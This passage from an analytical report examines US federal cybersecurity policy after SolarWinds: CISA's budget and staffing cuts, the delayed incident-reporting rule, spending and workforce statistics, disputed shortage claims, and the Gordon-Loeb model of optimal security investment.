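President Biden had signed an executive order on 12 May 2021, five days after the Colonial Pipeline attack. It addressed both problems GAO had identified by setting rules for keeping activity logs and removing contract terms that stopped suppliers from reporting attacks. It gave agencies 180 days to adopt multi-factor authentication and encryption. It also used the government's buying power, much as the National Research Council had recommended thirty years before. Companies that sold software to agencies would have to follow secure development practices, such as protecting the servers on which they built their products, and attest that they had.

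GAO found in April 2024 that agencies had fully completed 49 of the 55 leadership and oversight tasks in the order. Most of those tasks involved writing guidance, standards and plans, so the count is a better measure of paperwork than of network security. The order remains in force, but its requirements for vendors have weakened. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled a plan, from a later Biden order, for CISA to check vendors' attestations against evidence. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement for attestations and let each agency decide what proof to ask for. Officials called the old process burdensome and said it put compliance ahead of real security. They had a point, since a careless vendor can easily sign a form. But each agency can now ask a vendor for different proof, or for none.

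Congress also gave CISA more money after SolarWinds. The agency's budget rose from about $2.0 billion for the 2021 budget year to $2.9 billion for 2023, an increase of roughly a quarter after inflation, and a pandemic relief law in March 2021 added $650 million. Members of Congress repeatedly cited SolarWinds when they argued for the money, though some increase would probably have come anyway under a new administration interested in cybersecurity. In 2018, by contrast, Congress had barred new funds for the agency in the same act that created it.

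### A board to investigate attacks

The 2021 order also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and publishes what it learns. The transportation board is an independent agency with its own investigators and the power to compel evidence. The cyber board relied on voluntary cooperation and had about fifteen part-time members from government and from security and technology companies.

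The order directed the board to begin with SolarWinds, but the board never reviewed that attack. The Department of Homeland Security had it start with Log4j, a free software component in which researchers had found a serious flaw in December 2021, and explained that others had already studied SolarWinds closely. Those studies covered only parts of the attack. GAO's audit was meant to summarise the SolarWinds and Exchange incidents, how agencies responded and the lessons they drew. It did not cover why SolarWinds left its build server open to attack or what securing the server would have cost, both of which are needed to estimate underinvestment.

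The board's second review covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who talked their way into large companies. The third, published in April 2024, examined how attackers linked to China had read senior US officials' email in Microsoft's cloud. The board called that intrusion preventable and blamed a chain of errors and an inadequate security culture at Microsoft. Public accounts of failed prevention like this one had been missing since 1988. Microsoft responded by tying part of its executives' pay to security.

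In January 2025, the Department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, citing misuse of resources. The board was then working on a fourth review, of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telephone companies. No law specifically protected the board, so the Department could halt the review with a memo.

### The reporting law that has yet to take effect

In 2002 the National Research Council found no effective reporting of attacks. Twenty years later Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns raised by SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine made more urgent. Companies that run essential services will have to report a substantial attack to CISA within 72 hours of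 reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

The duty to report begins only when CISA issues a final rule on who must report and which incidents count. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organisations. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, less paperwork and closer alignment with other agencies' reporting rules. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. The White House was still reviewing it on 10 November. SC Media lists a shutdown of the Department among the causes of the delay.

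More than four and a half years after the law passed, it does not yet require any company to report an attack. Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report to CISA. On 9 November, CISA released a more detailed reporting form, which is voluntary for companies.

The delay in the reporting rule is partly defensible, since a badly drafted rule could overwhelm CISA with trivial reports and pull a company's specialists away from an attack in progress. But the delay also makes it harder to judge whether organisations spend enough on security, which depends on knowing how often attacks succeed.

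### GAO's unfinished recommendations

GAO first put information security on its list of high-risk government problems in 1997. From 2010 to November 2021 it made about 3,700 cybersecurity recommendations to agencies, and about 900 of them, or 24 per cent, were not fully implemented by the end of that period. A count published in June 2024 covered only the 1,610 recommendations in public reports on four main challenges. Agencies had not implemented 567 of these, or 35 per cent. Because the two counts cover different sets of recommendations, the higher percentage doesn't prove that agencies had slowed down.

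GAO was adding about 310 recommendations a year. If agencies took an average of three years to deal with each one, about 900 would be open at any time, even if they eventually dealt with every one. A backlog of that size therefore does not prove neglect either. Some recommendations take three years for good reasons, such as replacing an old system or waiting for a budget. An average of three years is still uncomfortably long for weaknesses that attackers already know how to exploit.

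The totals also count every recommendation equally, whether it concerns a missing document or an unprotected database. GAO can close a recommendation that an agency has refused, as it did with its 1989 proposal for a group to direct internet security, so the open total can fall without agencies fixing anything. The figures show that agencies have a large, lasting backlog of work that auditors think they should do, but not whether the cause is a shortage of money, staff or interest.

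### CISA loses a third of its staff

CISA's political trouble began with the 2020 presidential election. That November, President Trump dismissed the agency's first director, Christopher Krebs, who had publicly rejected claims that the election was stolen (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*). Conservatives also objected to CISA's work on false information about elections, which they regarded as censorship. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Department, wanted to abolish the agency.

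After Trump returned to office in 2025, the government began to shrink CISA. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025), in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*, reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people, including contractors. The cuts would affect the centre that analyses risks to infrastructure, the division that works with companies and the team that hunts for intruders. That same week Trump ordered a review of everything CISA had done over the previous six years and revoked Krebs's security clearance. Many staff left through buyouts and early retirement. Bhakta notes that the government also dismissed recent recruits, including members of the "red teams", which do preventive work by attacking systems to test them.

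By August 2026 nearly 1,000 employees had left or lost their jobs, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. The Department had by then moved from cutting staff to planning new hires. In March the acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire more than 300 people, and in June the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, promised to refill about 600 jobs. Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, reported in September that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, adds that operational teams and regional staff had priority. The most recent totals come from James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, in Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide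 Outages* (2026).

| CISA staffing | Number | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Employees before the cuts | Nearly 3,400 | Walkinshaw, November 2026 |
| Employees after the cuts | Roughly 2,200 | Walkinshaw, November 2026 |
| Employees needed | 2,800 | Mullin, June 2026 |
| Recruits awaiting clearance | About 250 | Andersen, September 2026 |
| Further posts the 2027 budget would abolish | Nearly 900 | Members of Congress, August 2026 |

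These numbers differ slightly. Walkinshaw's imply a loss of about 1,200 people, or 35 per cent, while the usual figure is nearly 1,000, or just under 30 per cent. Mullin told Congress in June that CISA was "about half-staffed", but 2,200 is 79 per cent of the 2,800 he said it needed. At a hearing in November he could not tell Walkinshaw how many fully onboarded employees the agency had. "About a third" is a fair summary of the loss, and nobody outside the Department can give a much more exact figure.

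Despite the hiring, the 2027 budget proposal would cut more than $700 million from CISA, about a quarter of what Congress gave the agency for 2023. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, warn that this could mean 900 more layoffs. Hundreds of posts are already empty, so abolishing 900 posts would not necessarily mean laying off 900 people, but it would leave little room for the recruits. Congress will make the final decision. Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*, notes that Republicans have approved some of the cuts so far and resisted others.

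### The case for the cuts and the reply

The administration has defended a smaller CISA on two grounds. The first is that the agency had strayed from its job. In its budget proposal for 2026, the White House spoke of returning CISA to its "core mission" of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure, and of ending what it called weaponisation and waste. The second is efficiency. Supporters of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which drove job cuts across the government, claim total savings of more than $215 billion. Dominik Lett, a budget analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, found so many errors in DOGE's accounts that the savings are hard to verify. Even an accurate government-wide total would not show whether CISA's employees were worth their salaries.

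If the aim was to stop work on election misinformation, the cuts went far beyond it, since red teams and risk analysts had other jobs. Efficiency is a more serious argument for the cuts, because an agency can lose staff and do the same work. Mullin maintains that CISA has "not missed a mission". Walkinshaw asked why, in that case, it needed hundreds more people. CISA could have met its missions and still need them if the remaining staff have been covering the gaps and cannot keep doing so. But Mullin's target of 2,800 staff is hard to reconcile with the view that the cuts removed only waste.

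Some testimony supports the critics. A former acting director of CISA has said that the reductions limited the agency's ability to support national security, and industry leaders and local officials told a senator that it had become less responsive. Most of this evidence reached the public through Democrats. Walkinshaw's northern Virginia district is also home to many people who build and defend government systems. The lawmakers who wrote to GAO in August acknowledged that little is known about the cuts' effects and asked for an investigation for that reason. GAO had not decided at the time whether to conduct one. In September Walkinshaw and two colleagues introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess whether it still has the people and skills for its tasks.

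Without such a study, nobody can say whether the agency's losses made the attacks of autumn 2026 any worse. Attacks also rose in countries that had not cut their cyber agencies.

CISA has had no confirmed director since January 2025. *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026) reports that Trump's first nominee withdrew in April 2026. Mullin said in June that a replacement was coming soon, but there was still none by November. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Starks that a confirmed director would help CISA compete for its priorities within the government. He thought White House staff were reluctant even to mention the agency to the president. However, Andersen, the acting director, has support from both parties in the House, and a former chief information officer of the Department said morale had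 recovered under him.

### Why the gains were easy to reverse

CISA lost staff because of a quarrel about elections and speech and a drive to shrink the whole government. The cuts came only months after the public learned of Salt Typhoon, when Washington was still well aware of the threat from foreign hackers. They therefore don't fit the common account in which budgets rise after an attack makes news, then fall after a few quiet years because people forget. Another prominent incident might not have protected the agency.

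How well each gain lasted depended a good deal on how hard it was to undo. The emergency power of 2015 is in a statute and survives. The review board and the vendors' attestations rested on executive decisions, which a later administration reversed with memos. The reporting law also survives, although officials have been able to delay it for years. CISA has a statute too, but the 2018 act requires only "a staff of analysts having appropriate expertise and experience", with no minimum number. The law therefore protects the agency's existence, but its size depends on each year's budget and the president's willingness to fill its posts.

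CISA is also a small part of the national effort. Other agencies employ their own security staff, and companies own most of the systems that need protecting, so total cybersecurity effort in the United States may well have grown while CISA shrank. But CISA does work that individual companies have little reason to do, such as warning one company about an attack on another. Its capacity to do this work is slow to rebuild because experienced staff have found other jobs and new hires wait months for clearances. Even if the Department fills all 600 jobs that Mullin promised, CISA will have about 600 fewer employees than at the start of 2025.

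## Spending and workforce statistics: how far effort grew and whether workers are scarce

No consistent count of cybersecurity effort goes back to 1988. The US government had no separate job category for security analysts until 2011, and its cybersecurity budget figures are comparable only from 2017 onward. The table pairs the earliest and latest figures that measure roughly the same thing, without adjusting for inflation. It includes civilian agencies' total IT spending for comparison.

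| Measure | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide spending on information security | $60 billion, 2012 | $213 billion, 2025 | 10% |
| US civilian agencies' cybersecurity funding | $5.9 billion, 2017 | $12.3 billion, 2025 | 10% |
| US civilian agencies' total IT spending | $44.9 billion, 2017 | $75.1 billion, 2025 | 7% |
| National Science Foundation's cybersecurity funding | $76 million, 2004 | $308 million, 2023 | 8% |
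| US information security analysts | 72,670, May 2012 | 190,650, May 2025 | 8% |

Anything that grows 8 to 10 per cent a year doubles in seven to nine years. US consumer prices rose 2 to 4 per cent a year over these periods, so most of the growth was real. On these measures, the claim that cybersecurity effort grew slowly is false for the past decade or so. It may still be true of the 1990s, but nobody kept the figures needed to check it.

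### Worldwide spending

The market research company Gartner (2025) put worldwide spending on information security at $193 billion in 2024 and $213 billion in 2025. Its latest forecast, according to Software Strategies Blog, is $247.5 billion for 2026 and $276.1 billion for 2027. Gartner's figure for 2012 was about $60 billion. Total IT spending grew more slowly over those years, so security's share rose from under 2 per cent to about 4 per cent.

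The series is not fully consistent, because the company revises past years and changes what it includes. It forecast 2018 spending at $96 billion, then at $114 billion eight months later. Revisions that large could hide a jump after any single incident, but they cannot explain why the total more than tripled.

### Federal budgets

The older federal figures come from reports that agencies made under a 2002 security law. The Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, converted them to 2013 prices and found a rise from $7.4 billion in the 2009 budget year to $12.8 billion in 2010. A change in what agencies reported is a more likely cause than a reaction to the intrusion into classified military networks in autumn 2008, because agencies can rarely hire and buy fast enough to raise spending by 73 per cent in a year, and the series later fell almost as abruptly. By 2014 the total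 was back up to $12.7 billion. Federal IT spending as a whole was steadier, growing by 1.8 per cent a year from 2009 to 2017, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Analytical Perspectives*.

Federal cybersecurity spending appeared to jump again after the theft of federal personnel records in 2015. *Perspectives on Federal Cybersecurity Spending*, a Congressional Research Service report from February 2016, notes that the White House requested $14 billion for the 2016 budget year and $19 billion for 2017, an increase of 36 per cent. Yet the Office of Management and Budget's *Cybersecurity Funding* later put actual funding for 2017 at $13.2 billion. Congress may have refused some of the money, but the two totals probably also counted different things. The Congressional Research Service could not find out how officials had arrived at the requests, and agencies had no common definition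 of cybersecurity. The Service thought a government-wide total might be "more of a curiosity" than a useful guide to policy.

The figures are more consistent from 2017, when Congress began to require a cybersecurity analysis in each budget. Civilian agencies are the best group to follow because the Defense Department's larger cyber budget also pays for attacks on other countries' systems. Schneier's *Examining the US Cyber Budget* lists the 2020 request as $9.6 billion for Defense and $7.8 billion for all civilian departments combined.

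Cybersecurity funding for civilian agencies was $5.9 billion in 2017 and about $8.6 billion in 2021. In its first budget after the SolarWinds compromise, the Office of Management and Budget cited the attack and asked for $9.8 billion, 14 per cent more. By 2024 the total had reached $13.0 billion, according to GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets are a Mixed Bag for FY 2026*. Funding grew about 10 per cent a year before SolarWinds and about 15 per cent a year after it. Inflation also rose over this period, and after adjusting for it, annual growth increased only from about 7 per cent to 9 per cent.

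SolarWinds probably added to that growth, but some of it would have come anyway. The request for all agencies, including Defense, had already risen from $15.0 billion for 2019 to the $18.8 billion that HSToday reports for 2021. The White House made the 2021 request in February 2020, ten months before anyone discovered the SolarWinds compromise.

Civilian funding has since stopped rising. GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026) reports $12.3 billion for 2025, an estimated $12.5 billion for 2026 and a request of $12.2 billion for 2027. Defense funding is still growing. GovWin's *Defense FY 2026 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Highlights* puts the department's classified cyber budget at $9.8 billion in 2021 and $14.3 billion in 2026, an increase of 8 per cent a year, though these figures use a different definition from the White House's.

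Civilian cybersecurity funding grew faster than IT spending between 2017 and 2025. It was equal to 13 per cent of the IT spending recorded in the Office of Management and Budget's *Information Technology and Cybersecurity Funding* (2024) for 2017, and 16 per cent for 2025. But FedScoop reports that the latest proposal would raise civilian IT spending from $67.9 billion to $75.7 billion and slightly reduce cybersecurity funding.

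State governments are the clearest case of slow growth. In a 2016 survey cited by the Office of Management and Budget, most states spent no more than 2 per cent of their IT budgets on security. Most also reported that their security budgets had stayed flat or grown by less than 5 per cent since 2014, a period that included the theft of the federal personnel records.

### Research money and reported attacks

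No single federal series covers security research, but several budgets list cybersecurity funding by the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the open academic work. The 2005 presidential committee put that funding at $76 million for 2004. The White House tables list $183 million for 2017, an estimated $168 million for 2018 and a proposed $153 million for 2019. The planned cuts came just after WannaCry and NotPetya. By 2023 funding was $308 million.

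The 2005 committee asked for an extra $90 million a year, which would have brought the Foundation's total to $166 million. In 2004 prices, the Foundation had about $141 million in 2017 and $191 million in 2023, so the increase came more than twelve years late. These figures may overstate the growth, because the later totals can include training and the protection of the Foundation's own network.

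Reported attacks grew much faster than any of these budgets. Clemens (2016), in *GAO*, reports that incidents at federal agencies rose by nearly 1,300 per cent between the 2006 and 2015 budget years, or about 34 per cent a year. But reporting rules strongly affected that count. Agencies reported about 60 per cent fewer incidents in 2016, after new guidelines excluded attempted scans. Budgets also do not have to keep pace with incidents, because blocking a thousand attempts can cost no more than blocking ten.

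### How many people work in security

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first published survey count of information security analysts is for May 2012. By May 2022 the number had more than doubled, to 163,690. Office Blues, a website that republishes the government's data, gives 190,650 for May 2025. About one American employee in 1,800 was a security analyst in 2012, and about one in 800 was by 2025. Growth has slowed from more than 8 per cent a year in the first decade to about 4 per cent a year since 2023.

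Each of these estimates pools three years of surveys, so a burst of hiring after an incident would show up only as a gradual rise. The category also leaves out many managers, engineers and network administrators who spend part or all of their time on security. Broader counts put the US cybersecurity workforce above a million, and some of the dispute about a shortage comes from switching between these definitions.

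### A gap built from survey answers

The best-known estimates of the workforce gap come from the professional body ISC2 (2025), which certifies security workers. It judged how many people were needed from survey answers and other data, and its annual studies gave these worldwide figures:

| Year | Active workforce | Workforce gap | Implied need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.8 million | 4.1 million | 6.9 million |
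| 2020 | 3.5 million | 3.1 million | 6.6 million |
| 2021 | 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 6.9 million |
| 2022 | 4.7 million | 3.4 million | 8.1 million |
| 2023 | 5.5 million | 4.0 million | 9.5 million |
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 4.8 million | 10.2 million |
| 2025 | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

The workforce column nearly doubles in four years, growing more than twice as fast as the number of US analysts, so part of the increase probably reflects changes in whom the studies counted. The last column matters more, because it shows that the number of people organisations supposedly needed rose by nearly half between 2021 and 2024. Respondents were estimating what their organisations would require to "properly secure themselves", regardless of budget.

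Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reports that in 2024 the cybersecurity workforce had stalled at 5.5 million while the gap reached 4.8 million. The estimated need for workers rose by about 700,000 while 37 per cent of respondents reported cuts to their security budgets, up from 30 per cent in 2023.

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) surveyed 16,029 people in mid-2025 but, for the first time since the annual estimates began, gave no figure for the workforce gap. ISC2's stated reason is that respondents now consider missing skills a more serious problem than missing people. The share reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44 per cent to 59 per cent, while the share who thought their staffing was about right rose from 30 per cent to 34 per cent.

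The same study found that 36 per cent of respondents' organisations had cut security budgets in the past year, 39 per cent had frozen hiring and 24 per cent had laid off security staff. A third of respondents said their organisations lacked the resources to staff their teams adequately. These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that employers simply cannot find people to hire.

Another weakness of the survey is that most people who work in security will say their team is too small, as most teachers and nurses would. Only 20 per cent of the respondents made final hiring decisions, and they were not asked to choose between hiring another analyst and spending the salary on something else.

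### Counting job advertisements

Vacancy counts at least record something employers did. CyberSeek's *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map* tracks online listings for security-related jobs in the United States. It is run by NICE, a federal education programme, with the trade association CompTIA and the labour-data company Lightcast. In 2023 the map showed 663,434 listings over twelve months. NICE (2025) reported 514,359 for the latest twelve months, up 12 per cent from about 457,000 the year before. Listings had therefore fallen by almost a third before that rise, at about the time the worldwide workforce gap widened by a fifth.

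CyberSeek also publishes a workforce gap. The 2023 announcement, which WRAL TechWire carried, put the supply at 69 workers for every 100 job openings and the shortfall at 466,225 people. But there were 1.1 million workers and only 663,434 openings. The figures are consistent only if "openings" includes jobs that people already held, which brings total demand to about 1.5 million. Taken literally, the ratio would wrongly suggest that three in ten vacancies had no possible candidate.

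Deccan Chronicle's *Cyber Talent Gap Widens as Hybrid Skill Demand Outpaces Supply* (2026) reports a claim from the consulting firm Accenture that 46 per cent of cybersecurity positions are vacant. American listings suggest a much lower rate. If every one of CyberSeek's 514,359 listings had stayed up for three months, about 129,000 would have been open at any one time, or roughly a tenth of all security jobs. Accenture's figure is closer to the 2024 workforce gap, which was 47 per cent of the implied need, so it may measure that kind of gap rather than vacancies.

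### What a shortage would do to pay

In economics, a shortage means employers want to hire more people at the going wage than are willing to work for it. Employers then outbid each other, pay rises, more people train for the work, and the shortage shrinks. It can persist for years if demand keeps growing faster than colleges can produce graduates, as Kenneth Arrow and William Capron described for engineers in 1959. While it lasts, pay should rise relative to other jobs and vacancies should take a long time to fill.

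Information security analysts' pay has hardly changed relative to other workers' pay. In May 2012 the median analyst earned $86,170 and the median American employee $34,750, a ratio of 2.48. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives $129,180 and $50,980 for May 2025, a ratio of 2.53. Over those thirteen years, median pay rose by 50 per cent for analysts and 47 per cent for all employees. Wagedex, which compiles the same government data, compares individual occupations from 2019 to 2025 and finds that pay rose by 29.5 per cent for analysts and 24.5 per cent for the median occupation, a larger gap but still less than one percentage point a year.

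Analysts earn 18 per cent more than the median for computer occupations, but about $5,000 less than software developers, who earn $134,040. Many developers have skills that security teams want, so employers desperate for analysts would presumably have raised analysts' pay to match by now.

Median salaries could hide a shortage if employers hired many beginners, whose low pay would pull the median down while experienced people received large raises. The spread of salaries shows little sign of this. Between 2022 and 2025, pay rose by about 14 per cent for the bottom tenth of analysts and about 15 per cent at both the median and the top tenth.

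Unemployment figures support the idea of a shortage a little better. Dark Reading's *More than 51,000 security pros employed in Q4* reports that a government survey found no unemployed security analysts in any quarter of 2011, when 3.9 per cent of computer professionals were out of work. Chabrow (2013) gives a rate of 0.9 per cent for 2012 but warns readers not to rely on it. The sample was plainly tiny, since the survey's count of analysts rose from 37,000 to 51,000 within 2011. These figures support little more than the conclusion that analysts could find work easily in those years.

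There is even less evidence on how long jobs stay open. Counts of job listings do not show whether a job took three weeks or nine months to fill, or whether the employer ever meant to fill it.

### RAND's answer in 2014

In *H4cker5 Wanted* (2014), Martin Libicki, David Senty and Julia Pollak of the research organisation RAND examined whether cybersecurity workers were scarce. They reviewed earlier studies and the economics of professional labour markets, and interviewed people in government, education and industry. They agreed that demand had risen sharply since about 2007 and that employers were struggling to hire. But they found that the shortage was mainly of the few people who could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year because they could find hidden intruders or unknown vulnerabilities.

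RAND expected the rest of the problem to largely solve itself, because higher pay was already drawing students into the field and they would graduate within a few years. The federal government was a partial exception, since its pay scales kept it from competing for the best people. RAND therefore recommended easing civil service rules, developing better tests for finding talented recruits and doing more to attract women, but not creating a major new training programme.

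The later statistics mostly support this forecast. The number of analysts more than doubled without a lasting rise in relative pay, as happens when supply keeps up with demand. The claim about a shortage at the top is harder to check, because the government's figures show that a tenth of analysts earned more than $199,850 in 2025 but do not separate out the much smaller group that RAND had in mind. Even when supply meets demand, society can still have too few defenders, because wages do not reflect the benefits of security to people other than the employer.

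### Too few people, too little money or too few first jobs

Employers' complaints about hiring have at least three possible causes, which call for different remedies. If too few people have the training, governments should pay for more of it. If employers will not pay for the staff they say they need, training more people will only lower wages or leave graduates unemployed. And if employers want only experienced people, newcomers cannot get the experience they need to be hired.

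The 2025 survey let respondents give several causes for the skills needs. Thirty per cent said they could not find people with the right skills, 29 per cent said they had no budget to hire enough people, and 10 per cent said they could not afford the suitable people who were available. By this count, money is at least as common an obstacle as a lack of candidates. Pay rises were modest, as 20 per cent of respondents had received none in the past year and 57 per cent had received less than 10 per cent.

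An employer who "cannot find" someone may be offering too little pay, so the answers blaming a shortage of people and a shortage of money overlap. A manager with a fixed salary range will see the problem as a lack of applicants, so the survey is more likely to overstate the shortage of people than the shortage of money.

Entry-level jobs are also scarce. Executive Gov, citing CyberSeek data, reports that there were fewer than 9,000 openings for entry-level specialists, almost 28,000 for mid-level analysts and more than 61,000 for advanced engineers. These figures cover only certain job titles, but the imbalance is large. Rodney Petersen, who directs NICE, responded by urging employers to create more junior posts, even though his programme's purpose is to promote training. The imbalance has since grown in the G7 countries, where advertised roles with senior titles increased by 65 per cent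 in a year and junior roles by 5.9 per cent, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026).

Most people enter security from other computing jobs, which partly explains the pattern. In the 2025 survey, 56 per cent had come through IT jobs and only 10 per cent through a cybersecurity education. Employers can therefore recruit a network administrator with five years' experience without paying for their early training. This makes sense for each firm, but if they all do it, fewer people will gain that experience.

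The pay data are evidence against a general shortage of trained people, though some specialities may well have a real one. Limited budgets best explain the period since 2023, because employers were cutting staff while reporting shortages. The lack of junior posts is probably both a result of tight budgets and a separate problem, since a manager who can hire only one person will choose someone who needs no training.

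### Who benefits from a shortage

Many of the organisations that publish these figures earn money when people believe them. ISC2 (2025) has more than 265,000 certified members and associates, and a reported workforce gap of 4.8 million helps promote its exams. CompTIA helps run CyberSeek and sells security certificates. Accenture sells services that a company might buy if it could not find its own staff.

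This commercial interest remains when the reported shortage is of skills rather than people. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) announces a survey of about 1,000 people in which 60 per cent of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills. The institute sells security training and certificates, so it stands to gain even more directly from a skills shortage than from a shortage of people, which employers might address by raising salaries instead of buying courses.

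None of this makes the survey answers false, and a body concerned only with publicity would probably not have withdrawn a figure that newspapers quoted every year. But RAND and the Bureau of Labor Statistics describe a fast-growing, well-paid occupation, not an emergency. They have nothing to sell, so their accounts deserve more weight where they disagree with sources that do.

### AI and the demand for security staff

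*The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the staffing company CyberSN counted 235,786 American security job postings from January to September 2026, 26.4 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest total in the four years it has tracked. The comparison with 2025 exaggerates the fall, because that year was unusually strong, and the 2026 total is only about 4 per cent below that of 2024. CyberSN makes its money by placing security workers, so it has no reason to invent a drop in demand for them.

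The mix of advertised jobs also changed. Postings for penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by trying to break in, fell by nearly half in a year. Since 2023, the share of postings for engineers and analysts who run defences has fallen from 47.1 to 41.5 per cent, while the share for governance, risk and compliance has risen from 9.4 to 14.8 per cent, with much of that gain coming from postings for lawyers. Postings for AI security engineers more than tripled, but only to about 2,400, or 1 per cent of the total.

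The fall in penetration testing could be due to AI, since software agents can now do much of the routine searching, or to tight budgets. We cannot tell which from the postings alone. Deidre Diamond, CyberSN's chief executive, attributed the swings in hiring of security chiefs to turnover among other executives. *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports more direct evidence of AI's effect from an industry survey, in which employers were cutting roles because of AI while looking for people to check its output.

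In the G7 as a whole, by contrast, demand for security staff grew by 9.5 per cent in the six months to March 2026, faster than before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*. That period ended before most of the American decline, and the figure includes six other countries. The share of G7 postings that asked for AI skills rose from 14.2 to 28.5 per cent in a year. In a survey by the network company Cisco, 49 per cent of employers said hands-on experience with AI agents was hard to find in junior candidates, though few beginners can have had any.

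AI also creates work for the people who remain. In a study ISC2 (2026) released in July, about two-thirds of participants were spending more time deciding when to trust or act on what AI produced. This checking takes experience, so AI may make senior staff more valuable while removing the routine tasks that juniors used to learn from.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its forecast for security analysts' jobs but still predicts growth. In August 2026 it projected a 21 per cent rise from 2025 to 2035, down from the 29 per cent it had projected for 2024 to 2034. The new figure is far above the 3 per cent it expects for all occupations over the decade, but it works out at about 2 per cent a year, a quarter of the rate since 2012. The bureau lists AI among the reasons for growth, because businesses will need people to secure their new AI systems.

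Worldwide security spending is expected to rise by another 11.6 per cent in 2027. If employers spend more on security while advertising fewer jobs, a growing share of the money must be going to software, services or higher pay. Headcount would then understate the growth of effort, and a smaller workforce might protect more systems than before. Budget figures can overstate that growth, because they rise whether or not the new tools work.

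## Economic models of why organisations spend too little on security

Spending that grows by 10 per cent a year may still be too low or too high. Economists judge this by working out what a firm would spend if it weighed costs and benefits correctly, then looking for reasons why that amount might not be best for society. This approach dates from *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), in which Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that insecurity is due at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical weakness.

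### The best amount for one firm

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should add to its existing protection for one set of information, such as a customer list. Without extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. The potential loss L is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. Spending z dollars lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), so the expected loss falls from vL to S(z, v)L. The firm should choose z to maximise the net benefit:

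[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum removes it. Under these assumptions, a firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. If even the first dollar would prevent less than that, the firm should spend nothing.

One of their formulas, in its simplest form, is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose v is 0.6 and α is 0.00001 per dollar, so that the first $100,000 halves the risk and the next $100,000 brings it down to a third of its original level. The last dollar prevents αvL/(αz + 1)² of expected loss. Setting that equal to 1 gives:

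z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

If an attack is certain and a breach would cost the firm $1 million, αvL is 6 and the best level of security spending, z, is about $145,000. Spending that amount lowers the risk of a breach from 60 per cent to 24 per cent.

A firm that spends the right amount on security therefore still suffers a breach about one time in four. This weakens an inference at the start of Gordon and Loeb's article. They cite a survey in which 91 per cent of respondents had detected breaches within a year, with losses averaging over $2 million among those who gave estimates, and suggest that many firms invest too little. Under their own model, firms spending the right amount could produce the same figures.

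Greater vulnerability does not always justify greater spending. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same α and a potential loss L of $400,000, a firm should spend money only if the vulnerability v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Their example of information too vulnerable to be worth protecting is a company's plan to sell one of its divisions, when so many people know about it that even mild secrecy would cost too much.

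### The 37 per cent ceiling and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both families of formulas, the firm should never spend more than vL/e, where e is about 2.718, or roughly 37 per cent of the expected loss. In the worked example the firm spends 24 per cent, and the share can never exceed 25 per cent with that formula.

The ceiling follows from a form of diminishing returns in which each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. At the best level of spending, z, the last dollar prevents one dollar of loss, which is a share 1/(SL) of the remaining expected loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share. If r is the fraction of the original risk that remains, then ln(1/r) is at least z/(rvL), so z is at most vL × r ln(1/r). Since r ln(1/r) is never greater than 1/e, z is at most vL/e.

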